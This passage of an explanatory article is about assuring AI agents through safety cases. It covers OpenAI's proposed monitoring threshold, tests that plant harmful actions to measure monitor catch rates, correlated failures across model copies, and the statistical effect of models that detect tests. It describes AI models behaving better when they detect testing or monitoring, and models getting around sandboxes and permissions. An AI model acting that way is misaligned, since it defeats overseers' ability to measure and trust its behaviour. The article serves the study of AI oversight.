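OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it is working towards. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because models develop complicated new behaviour as they become more capable. A list of safeguards is easier to produce than an argument that they are sufficient, and outsiders cannot yet tell which one OpenAI's reviewers usually receive.

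On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers share a set of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. This would make the quality of supervision a condition for continuing, which the 2025 frameworks did not clearly do. But OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check.

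One workable test might be to plant harmful actions in a model's runs and measure what share the monitors and staff catch. If that share fell below an agreed level, the company could no longer cite monitoring as a safeguard and would have to rely on something else, such as denying the model access to anything it could damage.

### Why AI agents are harder to assure

A model's track record is weaker evidence about the model that replaces it. Carmakers face this problem with new software too, but an AI company may replace a model within months with one that has new abilities and different faults. At 10,000 tasks a day, an agent can complete 900,000 in three months, which would be enough to set a very low upper limit on its failure rate, but that limit applies to a model the company is about to retire. Evidence about permissions, backups and sandboxes stays useful for longer, provided the company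 checks that the new model can't get around them.

Open-ended tasks make it hard to state operating limits. Manheim and Homewood note that control without a human watching requires designers to define in advance what the system may do, which they cannot do if its scope is unrestricted. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar weakness in the EU AI Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable. A company can restore some boundaries by giving each agent one kind of job and only the access it needs, but this makes the agent less useful.

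Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their trials are not independent. If the outcomes of n trials have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, 1,000 runs provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. A thousand copies of one model might also misread the same instruction on the same morning, which a thousand human employees are unlikely to do, and a team that could repair one damaged database would then have a thousand to repair. Staggering the work gives people time to notice the first failure.

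Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it detects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If it passes 1,000 tests, only 100 of them are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it detects every test, even a perfect score provides no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Replays of real tasks are harder to identify as tests than invented tasks are, and monitoring in ordinary use avoids the problem unless the model also behaves differently when it detects monitoring.
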